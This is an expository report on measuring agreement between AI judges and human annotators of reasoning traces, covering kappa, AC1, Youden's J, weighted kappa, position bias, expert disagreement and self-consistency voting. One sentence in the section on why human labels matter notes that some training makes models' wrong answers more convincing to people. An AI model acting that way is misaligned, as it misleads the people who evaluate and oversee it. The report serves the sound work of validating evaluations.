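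The lower figure is partly fair. In the sample with 10 unsound traces, half of the judge's 18 flags are false alarms, which matters to anyone who has to recheck them. But because kappa varies with the share of flawed traces, researchers can't compare kappas from samples where that share differs. This also undermines the verbal labels that often accompany kappa. Landis and Koch's widely used scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On their scale, the agreement between annotators and the judge that is right nine times in ten would be substantial, moderate or slight depending only on how many flawed traces were in the sample.

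A low kappa can be hard to interpret when agreement is high. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether models' answers contained particular steps of legal reasoning. They agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, was 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to the lopsided labels, which is plausible. But when almost every step is present, the data contain little evidence about whether annotators can recognise a missing one.

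### Gwet's AC1

Some statisticians respond to the paradox by defining chance differently. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but another p<sub>e</sub>. For two labels, with q as the share of "sound" labels averaged over the two raters, it is:

$$p_e = 2q(1-q)$$

AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as labels become more lopsided, whereas kappa's grows. AC1 therefore stays close to the agreement rate when one label dominates. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe this as an advantage over kappa in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. The difference can be large. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder.

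For checking AI judges, replacing kappa with AC1 may create a worse problem than it solves. A judge that passes all 100 traces, including five unsound ones, gets an AC1 of 0.95. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the two measures diverge so far because chance agreement can't be observed, and each coefficient derives it from a different model of how raters would label without really agreeing. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what a study measures and doesn't repair kappa. An AC1 of 0.8 therefore isn't equivalent to a kappa of 0.8, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1.

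### Sensitivity and specificity

A more direct solution is to report the judge's two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of unsound traces that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. Neither changes merely because a sample contains more or fewer unsound traces. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining them into Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or into balanced accuracy, which is their average. A judge that guesses at random or passes every trace has a J of 0.

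| Judge | Unsound traces | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 5 of 100 | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Right nine times in ten | 50 of 100 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Right nine times in ten | 10 of 100 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Catches half the flaws | 10 of 100 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% | 94% | 0.44 |

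Collot and colleagues' argument for J starts from what evaluators usually do with a judge, which is to compare models. If a share x of a model's traces is unsound, the judge will flag this share of them:

$$y = \text{sensitivity} \times x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$$

The difference between two models' flagged shares is J times the difference between their true shares. If 10% of one model's traces are unsound and 20% of another's are, the judge that is right nine times in ten flags 18% and 26%. It overstates both rates but shrinks the difference only from 10 points to 8. The judge that catches half the flaws flags 10% and about 14%. It gets the first rate right because its misses and false alarms cancel, but it shrinks the difference by more than half.

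The choice of measure can decide which judge a team adopts. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which contained a safety violation. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second has the higher agreement rate, 90% against 85%, and a slightly higher kappa, about 0.42 against 0.38 when calculated from the published counts. The first has the higher Youden's J, 0.61 against 0.49. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the models 75% of the time, compared with 68% when selecting by agreement rate.

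J gives equal weight to catching flaws and to passing sound traces, which may not suit every purpose. The judge with the higher J here also raised almost twice as many false alarms (133 against 69), so a team with little time to recheck flagged traces might reasonably choose the other judge. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately lets readers decide which matters more to them. Both figures are accurate only if the human labels are correct, and sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely when flaws are rare. With 10 unsound traces, for example, catching or missing one changes sensitivity by ten percentage points.

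### Judges that give scores

Many judges give a score, such as 1 to 5 for how well an argument supports its conclusion. The agreement rate and ordinary kappa then count a 4 in place of a 5 as just as bad as a 1. Weighted kappa uses a penalty that grows with the distance between the two scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty observed}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the distance between the two scores if the weights are linear, or by the square of that distance if they are quadratic. Quadratic weights therefore penalize one large disagreement more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses quadratic weights to measure agreement on its score of how closely a proposed law matches the structure of the correct one. Weighted kappa was 0.84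 between the judge and the experts' combined scores, and ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled. It can handle more than two raters and items that some raters skipped, and the researcher chooses the penalty for disagreement to suit the scale. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses alpha with squared differences to compare two groups of Korean lawyers with ten AI judges on 44 legal problems. The lawyers agreed strongly with one another, and the stronger models agreed strongly with the lawyers, but weaker open-weight models did not.

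Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only whether the judge puts the traces in the same order as the experts. Suppose the experts give the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 traces each, and a judge gives every trace exactly one point more. The measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0% | how small the misses are |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | how small the misses are |
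| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 | whether the judge is too generous or too harsh |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | whether the judge is too generous or too harsh |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.67 | whether the judge is too generous or too harsh |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | that every score is one point too high |

A perfect rank correlation is enough for deciding which of two traces is better, but not for deciding whether a trace that scores 4 is good enough to rely on. For that, researchers can also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the humans', as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* does. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), LLaMA-3-8B scored responses an average of 23 points higher than nine human annotators did on a 100-point scale, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. These are small,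 older models, and their correlations with the human scores were also low, at 0.28 and 0.34.

Correlation also depends on whether researchers compare single traces or averages. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well AI agents plan experiments, the judge's average scores for each model had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with two experts' averages. For individual traces, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.72. Errors on single traces partly cancel in an average, so a judge may be good enough to rank models but not to decide whether a particular trace is sound. The correlation between the two experts fell similarly, from 0.94 for averages to 0.65 for individual traces.

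### Judges that repeat themselves

Researchers sometimes rerun a judge on the same items and present its consistency, called test-retest reliability, as evidence of quality. Tiwari's two judges gave identical scores three times in a row for 97% and 92% of responses, even though they matched the human annotators poorly.

The largest study of this problem, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, which had to choose between two responses on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, and RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

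Two of the judges were highly repeatable but also had a strong position bias, meaning they tended to favour a response because it came first or because it came second. Norman and colleagues measure this bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the first position, so it ranges from 0 (no bias) to 0.5. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest alpha of any judge on MT-Bench, 0.992, and also the highest position bias, 0.192. On JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the responses swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a judge can be repeatable without much position bias, as it had an alpha of 0.958 and a bias of only 0.004.

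A low bias score can hide inconsistent verdicts. Minimax M2.7 scored only 0.020, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the responses changed. Presumably some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they cancelled out in the score. The share of verdicts that flip is therefore the safer figure to report. As a remedy, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting a win only if the same response wins both times.

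Norman and colleagues' judges were repeatable partly because the team set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier kept the output random and ran three open-weight judges three times each. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Removing the randomness did not make the judges more accurate. On a test of whether summaries contradict their source, Qwen 3 had a balanced accuracy of 79.2% without randomness, 79.4% on average with it, and 80.6% by majority vote over three random runs.

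Some reliability figures depend more on the test items than on the judge. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which psychologists use to check whether the questions on a test are consistent with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for error-free labels. Reading 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore imply that a perfect judge is no more reliable.

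### Different benchmarks, different rankings

A judge's agreement with the reference labels also depends heavily on the benchmark. In Norman and colleagues' results, kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, while on MT-Bench all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Rankings changed too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and Minimax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

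Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the MT-Bench scores are so close that a difference of 0.01 can move a judge several places. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.47 to 0.28, and Minimax's rose from 0.43 to 0.72. MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the response people prefer, while JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one, so a team that needs a judge of reasoning would learn more from JudgeBench.

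### How much of the MT-Bench gap is due to chance?

Norman and colleagues' main result is that the judges' agreement rates on MT-Bench exceed their kappas by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (first response better, second better, tie), which they describe as balanced, so chance agreement is about one third. They write that agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

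This doesn't follow from the formula. With chance agreement at one third, 82% agreement gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.73, only 9 points below the raw agreement. An agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48 could describe the same comparisons only if chance agreement were about 71%, which is impossible with balanced labels.

The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues calculate the agreement rate only where the human picked a winner, leaving out ties. They mention no such restriction for kappa, and they assume three labels when discussing it, so kappa appears to include ties. The original MT-Bench results support this. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time without ties, where chance agreement is 50%, and 66% of the time with ties, where it is 33%. Those rates correspond to kappas of about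 0.70 and 0.49. The gap between agreement and kappa is therefore about 15 points without ties and 17 with them. Comparing the 85% agreement without ties to the kappa of 0.49 with ties gives a gap of 36 points, very close to the one Norman and colleagues report.

About half of their gap therefore seems to come from using different sets of comparisons, not from chance. Their advice to report kappa alongside the agreement rate is still good, provided both cover the same items. A kappa near 0.48 on MT-Bench mainly suggests that AI judges and people often disagree about when two responses are equally good, not that most of the 85% agreement was luck.

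### What researchers report in practice

Validation studies for judges of reasoning traces are typically small, with the researchers themselves as annotators. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 100 traces according to whether the model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Kappa was 0.94 between the judge and each researcher, and 0.96 between the two researchers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked a judge on 664 rubric items from 100 training examples. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether the response met the criterion in 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. When both named the step that the criterion applied to, they picked the same one 80.7% of the time.

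Researchers often set a minimum agreement score, which means little unless they say which statistic it applies to. The project plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written humanitarian reports, required "agreement" of at least 0.7 without naming a measure. All four judges met this threshold on the agreement rate, with scores from 0.79 to 0.91, but only one met it on kappa. One of the other judges reached a kappa of 0.76 on reports by professionals but only 0.47 on the machine-written reports it was supposed to assess.

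The broadest picture comes from medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges and summarised how closely the judges matched human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

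These figures are encouraging, but the rows come from different sets of studies, so the 0.05 difference between the first two medians doesn't estimate the effect of chance agreement. One study reported both an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Correlations tended to be lower for subjective tasks such as rating counselling responses, and higher for tasks such as scoring clinical skills.

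Agreement can also change sharply with the material or the reference label. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered. Another judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first figure counts agreement with any expert, so a high score is easier to reach when the experts disagree more among themselves.

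## What human labels can and cannot show about reasoning

All these agreement statistics take the human labels as given, so they can't show whether the experts had good grounds for their labels or what it means when experts disagree.

### Why experts disagree

Suppose two of three lawyers call a trace sound and the third calls it unsound. She may have read the rubric differently, perhaps because it doesn't explain whether a missing citation makes a step invalid. She may hold arguments to a stricter standard than her colleagues, or she may have misread step 4. The trace may also be borderline, with both labels defensible. The vote is 2 to 1 in every case, but the evaluator should rewrite the rubric in the first case, choose a standard in the second, correct the label in the third and record both labels in the fourth.

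Unclear categories seem to explain much of the disagreement between two expert labellers in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. The experts labelled whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim after a user objected. Their kappa was 0.54 with these four labels, and 0.67 when the researchers merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced".

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI responses met specific criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two raters and about 77% of labels were passes, so random labelling at that pass rate would have split roughly 35% of cases.

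Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in labels and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise, but it must also include real differences in quality between responses. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5 but explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluators can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving raters fuller information.

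### What a single label leaves out

Combining experts' labels into one, by vote or discussion, hides why anyone dissented. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also end in unanimity because a junior expert deferred to a senior one.

Forced-choice labels can also lose information before anyone combines them. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater could reasonably accept more than one label. Suppose ten experts must call each of two traces sound or unsound. On the first trace, six think only "sound" is defensible and four think only "unsound" is. On the second, all ten think either label would do, and six happen to choose "sound". Both traces get a 6–4 vote, even though the experts are divided about the first and agree that the second is borderline. Guerdan and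 colleagues prove that nobody can infer from forced choices which labels raters would have accepted, unless the instructions tell raters what to choose when several apply.

This can lead a team to pick the wrong judge, because people and models may resolve borderline cases differently. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using every label the raters considered acceptable. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight models, the standard method ranked the best judge of toxic comments second to last.

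These results depend partly on an assumption about how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, because the human data contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values, and the 31% loss is the worst result they found, not a typical one. Evaluators can fix the problem with forced choices with little effort, by adding a clearly defined "both defensible" option or asking raters to mark every label they would accept. If they already have forced-choice labels, having raters label about 100 items both ways recovers most of the missing information.

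### Agreeing with experts as well as they agree with each other

Some AI judges agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, which researchers often treat as the standard to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas report that both rates of agreement ranged from 55% to 75% for HealthBench. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge exceeded that standard, matching an expert on 82.2% of labels, while two experts matched each other on 77.5%.

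It is tempting to conclude that such a judge is as good as an expert, or better. Suppose three experts label traces sound or unsound, and each states the profession's usual view 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both state the usual view or both depart from it:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A judge that always states the usual view agrees with each expert 80% of the time, so it appears to beat the human standard by 12 points. It also matches the experts' majority vote about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), which is the figure for the judge in the example of 100 traces. None of these figures depends on whether the usual view is right:

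| | Usual view always right | Usual view right on 80% of traces | Usual view always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Judge agrees with an expert | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge agrees with the majority | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Judge is correct | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| An expert is correct | 80% | 68% | 20% |

The judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other because it is more consistent. Either of two experts may depart from the usual view, but the judge always gives it, so the judge and an expert disagree only when the expert departs from it. Kappa doesn't correct for this because it is calculated from the same labels.

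Choosing a judge by its agreement with experts can favour the less accurate one. If the experts' usual view is right on 80% of traces, a judge that is always correct would agree with each expert only 68% of the time. A judge that repeats the usual view would agree with them more often, so a team comparing the two would pick it, even though it is wrong on 20% of traces.

A judge can also match experts as often as they match each other, yet frequently differ from them on the items where they agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge labeled whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. It matched an expert 70.9% of the time, and two experts matched each other 69.0% of the time. But when both experts chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. This rate rose to 85.2% with the merged labels, so the judge differed from the experts mainly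 on the finer distinctions.

### Judges and annotators on human-rights cases

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tests judges on reasoning that is hard to grade. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. They used three prompts, one of which gave an expert's step-by-step method. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared the model's reasoning with the Court's own. The students covered 22 cases.

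The judges agreed with one another more than the students did when scoring, from 1 to 5, how fully the model carried out each step (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges shared a pattern of their own and can't replace human annotators.

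The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The students gave mostly 4s and 5s and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so alpha was bound to be low, but their scores also did little to separate better reasoning from worse. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the standard formula puts the reliability of three students' average at 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. A judge that perfectly measured what the students' scores had in common would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks respectable compared with that limit. All six raters also ranked the three prompts in the same order, with the expert's method first.

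Ratings of the reasoning were almost unrelated to whether the predictions were correct. Reasoning behind correct predictions averaged 4.27 and reasoning behind incorrect ones averaged 4.20, a correlation of 0.08. Compared with the plainest prompt, the expert's method raised the students' average score from 3.95 to 4.45, but its predictions were right in 77% of cases, the same accuracy as always predicting a violation.

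This result is weak evidence at best. With 60 rated responses, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with values from about −0.2 to 0.3, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same cases appear several times. The Court also relied on submissions that were not in the model's input, so sound reasoning from the available facts could lead to the wrong prediction.

### Lenient judges of medical answers

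In one medical study, AI judges' verdicts differed from physicians' in a consistent direction. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had four models respond. A good response would recognise that information was missing, ask for it or avoid a confident answer. Four AI judges marked the responses, and three physicians, including Afrasyab, marked 50 of them without seeing which model had written them or what the judges had decided.

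| Rater | Responses judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Second independent clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| First independent clinician | 52% |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter independent clinician, by more than chance would readily explain. Unanimity among the judges helped only partly, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four passed.

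Whether the judges were too lenient depends on which clinician sets the standard. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. The two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of responses, with a kappa of 0.47. A majority vote doesn't settle which standard is right, because the published agreement figures imply that Afrasyab was never outvoted and the majority label matched his on all 50 responses. He discloses his involvement and treats the majority label as secondary for this reason.

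The deletions were also flawed. Afrasyab counted 24 of the 33 shortened conversations behind the sample that broke off mid-word, and 14 that still contained enough information to answer. The judges' average pass rate was 4 points above the majority label where the message ended cleanly and 27 points above it where the message broke off mid-word. Only 12 responses were to messages that ended cleanly, but part of the gap may reflect how the raters treated visibly broken messages rather than a difference in medical caution.

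### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

A judge or model that disagrees with an expert may also be right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations supplied by theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers checked with the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions and that Astra's answer was right in every such case.

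Errors of this kind are common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists classified 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers and 95 to faulty grading, leaving only 19 real mistakes by the models. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong reference answer that the model matched.

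As a model improves, its disagreements with an expert are more likely to be the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert is wrong on 5% of questions and a model on 2%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 7% of questions, and the model will be right in roughly seven out of ten of those disagreements. An evaluator who grades the model against the expert's answers would count every disagreement as the model's error.

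When a physicist and a model disagree, the physicist can settle the matter by redoing the calculation. A philosopher who rejects an argument that a model accepts usually has no equivalent test, so a mistake in her label may never be discovered. Models' strong results in physics make it harder to assume that the human is right whenever the two disagree, though they don't show that models reason better than experts in philosophy or law.

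### Why human labels still matter

The best reason to use human labels is that they come from outside the system being tested. Repeated runs, other models' answers and coherence scores computed by a model may all share the errors of the model they are meant to check. Experts also make mistakes, but partly for different reasons. Human labels aren't fully independent of the model, because models learn from human writing and some training makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

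The value of human labels depends on how evaluators collect them. Experts who label independently can't copy one another, and a record of their original labels shows how far they differed before any discussion. Written reasons give others a specific claim to check. For example, "step 3 ignores the exception in the second clause" is easier to verify than "unsound". An adjudicator who reads the reasons can tell why two experts disagree, and should correct a label only if one of them overlooked the clause, not if they read the rubric differently or hold different standards.

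The physics audit shows how well this can work. Ansari and colleagues matched each question to a specialist, who checked the question and reference answer before marking the model's response. One reviewer explained that a question about the energy of a quantum system didn't specify which of two conventions applied, which changed the answer by a factor of four. Adding the convention gave the question a single answer. On a benchmark of 50 condensed-matter problems, reviewers repaired 29 and discarded one. The faulty material had been written by experts, and the reviewers found the faults by examining it more carefully.

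In law as well, a reviewer's comment can show what to fix when a low score alone would not. A reviewer in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* noted that the model called the evidence strong support for finding a restriction unlawful but did not decide the point, as a court must, before moving to the next step.

Human labels can also corroborate findings from other methods. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research agents built on three models, all now well behind the frontier. Its automated tests suggested that an agent's performance depended much more on the underlying model than on the software around it. Two experts who labelled reasoning traces by hand reached the same conclusion.

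None of these precautions protects against a mistake the whole profession shares, because the experts will all give the same reason for it and leave the adjudicator nothing to resolve. The choice of experts therefore matters as well as their number. A specialist from another school of thought is more likely to question the shared view, though including her will probably lower the agreement rate.

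## Convergence of repeated answers and of different models

Evaluators often check whether a model repeats its conclusion, or whether other models reach it too, because asking a model the same question ten more times costs far less than hiring another expert. The more often the answers share an error, the weaker their agreement is as evidence for the conclusion.

### Measuring convergence

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times how long a tenant has to appeal against an eviction order. Four answers are "30 days", two are "one month", three are "14 days" and one is "60 days". If the answers form groups of sizes n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub> and so on, out of n in total, the usual measures are:

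$$\text{majority share} = \frac{\max_j n_j}{n} \qquad \text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)} \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\log_2\frac{n_j}{n}$$

The majority share is the fraction of answers in the largest group. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two answers picked at random match. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, from 0 bits if all ten match to 3.32 bits if all ten differ. All three depend on what counts as the same answer:

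| Rule for "same" | Group sizes | Majority share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 1.85 |
| "One month" counts as 30 days | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Same verdict on an appeal lodged on day 20 | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The convergence rate is the share of questions on which the answers converge, so it also needs a threshold for how many answers must match. For example, a model might answer each of 100 questions ten times, with all ten answers matching on 30 questions, eight or nine matching on another 25, and six or seven matching on another 30. Its convergence rate would be 30% if convergence requires unanimity, 55% if it requires a majority share of at least 0.8, and 85% if it requires a simple majority.

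The same choices arise when comparing different models. Jordanova (2026) asked five frontier models to rate claims submitted by users of a fact-checking platform on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the 997 claims that all five rated, they gave identical verdicts on only 37%, but their verdicts were at most one step apart on 77%.

Answers are more likely to agree by chance when a question has fewer options. Five models that guess at random will all agree on 1 in 16 yes-or-no questions, but on only 1 in 256 questions with four options.

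Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers agree more often. If a model at temperature 1 chooses between two one-word answers with odds of 3 to 1, halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1. The chance that ten runs all match rises from about 6% to about 35%, although the model itself has not changed. At temperature zero the runs nearly always match, so their convergence is almost worthless as evidence.

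### Grouping open-ended answers

Researchers can count numbers or multiple-choice letters as the same answer when they match exactly, but two runs rarely phrase a legal or philosophical conclusion the same way. Researchers usually group such answers with a model that checks whether one text implies another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method that treats two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. Two versions of this method scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on three measures of how well their groups matched a human's, where 1 is a perfect match.

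Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because the right grouping depends on the purpose. "The argument fails because its second premise is false" implies "The argument fails", but not the reverse, so the rule puts them in different groups. That suits an evaluator who wants to know the model's reason, but one who only wants to know whether the model accepts the argument should merge them.

Splitting equivalent answers makes convergence look too low, and merging different ones makes it look too high. Even "one month" and "30 days" are different deadlines in most months. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small model that checks implication between answers on two sets of trivia questions. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. Every method that used agreement to detect errors also became slightly worse at it, so a looser matching rule isn't necessarily better.

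### Why voting over repeated answers can help

Self-consistency voting uses convergence to choose an answer. The model works through the same question many times at a temperature above zero, and a program takes the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that voting over 40 samples improved the arithmetic scores of all four models tested. The score of one, Google's PaLM-540B, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

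The usual explanation, given in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Condorcet's theorem, which covers only two options, requires voters to be right more than half the time. With more options, the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time and seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win a large enough vote. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, that answer will almost always win instead.

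This gives a formula for the benefit of voting. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that a single run answers question i correctly. With enough runs, the gain in accuracy over N questions is:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right answer likeliest}} (1-p_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong answer likeliest}} p_i\right]$$

Voting removes occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right, but also lucky correct answers on questions it usually gets wrong. Accuracy rises only if the first effect is larger.

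### "Consensus is Not Verification"

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue that voting stops helping where nobody can check the answers automatically. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes-or-no and true-or-false questions, drawing 25 answers per question at temperature 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0.

They combined the answers in five ways: taking a majority vote, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting votes by predicted popularity, and applying the "surprisingly popular" rule. That rule picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. It is meant for questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, but those who know the right answer expect that mistake, so "no" gets more votes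 than predicted.

No method gave a consistent gain. Here is how the majority vote compared with the average single answer at temperature 1.0, in percent correct:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam (35 questions) | Factual questions (100) | Forecasts (100) | Common sense (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 → 29 | 61 → 61 | 53 → 54 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 → 12 | 74 → 80 | 50 → 49 | 63 → 39 |
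| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 → 9 | 80 → 80 | 49 → 45 | 65 → 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28 → 25 | 75 → 77 | 50 → 50 | 52 → 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 → 20 | 70 → 70 | 52 → 52 | 76 → 77 |

These results are weaker evidence about voting than they seem. The forecasts concerned events after the models' training data ended, and single answers were right about half the time. Voting can't help models that are only guessing, even if their errors are independent. The exam subset has only 35 questions, and the exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models of 2024 could answer. A yes-or-no question was therefore likely to be kept only if those models shared the wrong answer, which would explain why the scores are far below 50%. Reversing the "surprisingly popular" rule was right 80% of the time on this subset, which is unremarkable because reversing most of the models' answers would have worked too.

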